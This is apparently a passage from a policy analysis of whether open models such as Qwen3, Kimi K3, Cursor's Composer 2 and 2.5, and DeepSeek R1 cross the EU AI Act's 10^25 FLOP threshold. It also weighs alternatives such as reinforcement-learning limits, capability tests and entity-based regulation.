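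Further training would bring Qwen3-32B to 10^25 FLOP in fewer GPU-hours through pretraining than through reinforcement learning. Pretraining would take another 16 trillion tokens and about 2.5 million H800-hours at 35% utilization, or $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning would take about 12 trillion rollout tokens and between 4.3 million and 17 million GPU-hours at 5–20% utilization, or $9 million to $35 million at the same price.

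Larger open base models are likely to cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold before any reasoning training begins. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so 16 trillion pretraining tokens would be enough to reach it. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on as many tokens as K2.5, that took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Synthetic data may matter more than rollouts

The totals above leave out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which also counts toward cumulative compute. For Qwen3, this adds much more uncertainty than reinforcement learning does, because the Qwen team generated trillions of tokens for pretraining, and any generated text they discarded counts too.

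Qwen3-32B would reach 10^25 FLOP if the team had generated about 21 trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model. Producing five trillion tokens of usable text would take nearly that many, 20 trillion, if the model wrote four candidates for each one kept. The team may well have generated far less or used a smaller model, so Qwen3-32B is probably below the threshold, but its published token count isn't enough to confirm this.

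The guidelines include no rule for dividing the compute used to generate synthetic data when a company trains several models on the same data. If the full amount counted toward each model, it would add as much to the total for Qwen3's smallest model as to the total for its largest.

Whether a dataset is public also affects how much compute a developer must count. Prime Intellect could leave out most of the compute used to generate INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning examples because they came from public datasets. If the company had generated the same examples privately, it would have had to count at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP for them.

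### Composer on either side of the line

Cursor attributes 75% of Composer 2's compute and 85% of Composer 2.5's to its own additional training on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Whether the models exceed 10^25 FLOP depends partly on whether those shares measure FLOP. If they do, the totals are 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25, and Cursor's additional training alone would exceed 10^25 for both models.

If the shares measure GPU-hours, we have to convert them to FLOP. Reinforcement learning has lower GPU utilization, so the table below covers two cases, in which a Cursor GPU-hour yielded a third or a tenth as many FLOP as a Moonshot GPU-hour.

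| Reading of Cursor's shares | Composer 2, total FLOP | Composer 2.5, total FLOP | More than a third added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | Both |
| GPU-hours, with a third of the FLOP per hour | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Both |
| GPU-hours, with a tenth of the FLOP per hour | 7.8 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Only Composer 2.5 |

In the last case, both models would fall just below the EU threshold. Cursor would have added 30% to K2.5's training compute to make Composer 2 and 57% to make Composer 2.5.

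Composer 2 would still exceed 10^25 FLOP if each Cursor GPU-hour performed at least 22% as many FLOP as one of Moonshot's, and Composer 2.5 would need only 12%. The B300 chips that Cursor used for continued pretraining are about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as H800s in 8-bit arithmetic. If Moonshot used H800s and Cursor did all its training on B300s, Cursor would reach 23% to 25% of Moonshot's FLOP per GPU-hour with a tenth of Moonshot's utilization, just enough for Composer 2 to cross the threshold.

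Cursor's continued pretraining makes a low total even less likely, because it should run at much higher utilization than reinforcement learning. Assuming both companies used equally fast chips and reinforcement learning ran at a tenth of pretraining's utilization, Composer 2 would cross 10^25 if continued pretraining took 14% of Cursor's GPU-hours, and Composer 2.5 would cross it if continued pretraining took 2%. Both models are therefore probably above 10^25, provided Cursor's shares are roughly right.

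Under the guidelines, Cursor would then be the provider of both models. The European Commission says developers must count the compute used to produce any weights they start from, so K2.5's pretraining counts toward the total. K2.5 appears to be below 10^25, though Moonshot's post-training and synthetic data could add to its total. The guidelines cover inherited systemic risk only when the original model is already classified as having systemic risk, so for Composer the presumption would come directly from Article 51.

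Cursor's model probably counts as general-purpose, though Cursor could argue that a coding assistant doesn't. The Commission excludes models that can handle only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But it counts code as text, and a model built on K2.5 can presumably still do much more than write software.

A provider can also try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Cursor's marketing would make this difficult for Composer 2.5, which it promotes as having "frontier-level intelligence". The company lists a score of 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of software repair in several programming languages, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Cursor would have to base its argument on the model's abilities outside coding.

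Both Composer models remain well below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Composer 2.5 used at most about 40% of that amount, including K2.5's pretraining. The larger model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI would use ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. That would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the shares for Composer 2.5 refer to FLOP, but it could be as low as about 9 × 10^25 FLOP if they refer to GPU-hours.

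### Do cumulative thresholds still capture reinforcement learning?

Counting compute across all training stages should eventually capture even a developer that moves most of its budget into reinforcement learning, because further growth in reinforcement learning would show up in the total. Ord estimates that by November 2025 companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by almost a million, which he considers impossible in the foreseeable future.

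Based on Epoch AI's estimate, pretraining GPT-5, a closed model, took roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, already above the EU threshold. Its r* for 10^26 is about 1.9, near the top of the range of 0.1 to 2 that Epoch AI assumed for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 probably stayed below the American threshold, but reinforcement learning alone could have pushed it above that threshold.

The threshold works much less well while reinforcement learning is a small part of total compute, as it still is for most open models. The training behind R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 added only about 0.4% to its cumulative compute. At V3's size, a developer could increase post-training compute more than 300-fold from R1's level without crossing 10^25. If Ord's slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase held over that range, the increase could add almost 40 points on a suitable test, though the curve would probably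 flatten before reaching that level.

Distillation adds even less compute. Microsoft's fine-tuning of Phi-4 on examples from o3-mini added 0.16% to the model's compute, bringing it to about 8% of the EU threshold. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's training of o3-mini doesn't count toward Phi-4's total, so a model trained this way can learn from one above the threshold while staying far below it.

A practical reason for the exclusion is that a modifier often can't know how much compute went into a teacher, and one teacher can supply thousands of students. Even if the count for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to include all the training compute behind R1, the total would be only 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

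Ord attributes most of the early gains from reasoning training to letting models write longer answers, which adds no training compute. In an earlier 2025 paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he argued that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would undermine rules based on training thresholds. Two users of the same open weights can get quite different capabilities depending on how much compute they use for each answer, while the model's legal status stays the same.

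Research by other companies can also lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. Denain and Wu note that a competitor can learn what works from leading companies and reproduce their results at a fraction of the original cost. Discussions of compute thresholds usually refer to the final training run, and the EU's count also excludes exploratory experiments.

Digital Magazin raises the related objection that an efficient architecture could develop more dangerous capabilities with less compute than an inefficient model just above the threshold. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds.

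Defenders of thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that it is still the best available first filter, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it. They thought crossing a threshold should trigger closer examination but shouldn't by itself decide what a developer has to do. The fiftyfold error in the early R1 estimate suggests that outsiders can't easily verify compute when a developer doesn't disclose its reinforcement learning settings. But R1's total compute was below 10^25 with either estimate.

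Under European law, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This could cover a strong reasoning model trained with little compute. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks that the Commission set aside for the year. The Commission did plan to review the compute threshold.

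In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up by saying that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle and that a panel of 60 scientific experts advises the Commission, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her defence addresses the concern about training after release, but not the one about large gains from small amounts of compute.

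The Commission also sent companies formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, some about safety, security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission didn't name the recipients. If their responses are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely only on a developer's FLOP count.

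### Changing the threshold or adding other tests

Political pressure in Europe has mostly been for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

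By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. A higher threshold would keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, but it would also leave open reasoning models further below it. At 10^26, even Composer 2.5 would fall outside the presumption.

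Lowering the threshold would cover more reasoning models, but it couldn't separate them from their base models. To cover R1, the threshold would have to be below 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, would then be at the threshold before any reasoning training, and both Qwen3 models and Qwen2.5-32B would be above it. R1 and V3 differ by less than 1% in cumulative compute, much less than the 30% error the guidelines allow.

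A separate threshold for reinforcement learning would distinguish R1 from V3. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would only just cover R1-Zero, whose estimated compute ranges from 7.9 × 10^21 to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The same limit would miss DAPO, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and R1's distilled students. Developers could also stay under the limit by replacing some reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on another model's answers. The limit would also apply to a run regardless of how good its results were.

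Capability tests address the problem more directly. Article 51 already allows the Commission to use benchmarks and other technical tools, and the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, has studied how this might work. In October 2025 the Centre published six reports, including ones on safety benchmarks, compute thresholds and changes in model behavior, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

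A developer can't know test results before training, when it has to decide whether to notify the Commission. Scores also depend on how long the model may reason and which tools it can use, so a legal test would need to specify those conditions. An open model's result might not hold for long, since anyone can train the model further or let it use more compute per answer. Regulators could still use a compute threshold to choose which models to test first.

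*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies according to their size or research spending instead. Such a rule would apply even if a developer moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning or divided its research among many small runs. The revenue test in SB 53 is a partial version of this, but it takes effect only after a model has passed 10^26.

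By Denain and Wu's figures, a hypothetical threshold of $1 billion a year in research compute spending would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which each spent far less. Such a rule would do little about open reasoning models from smaller companies. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover companies whose research has nothing to do with advanced language models, unless the law combined it with a test of the models themselves.
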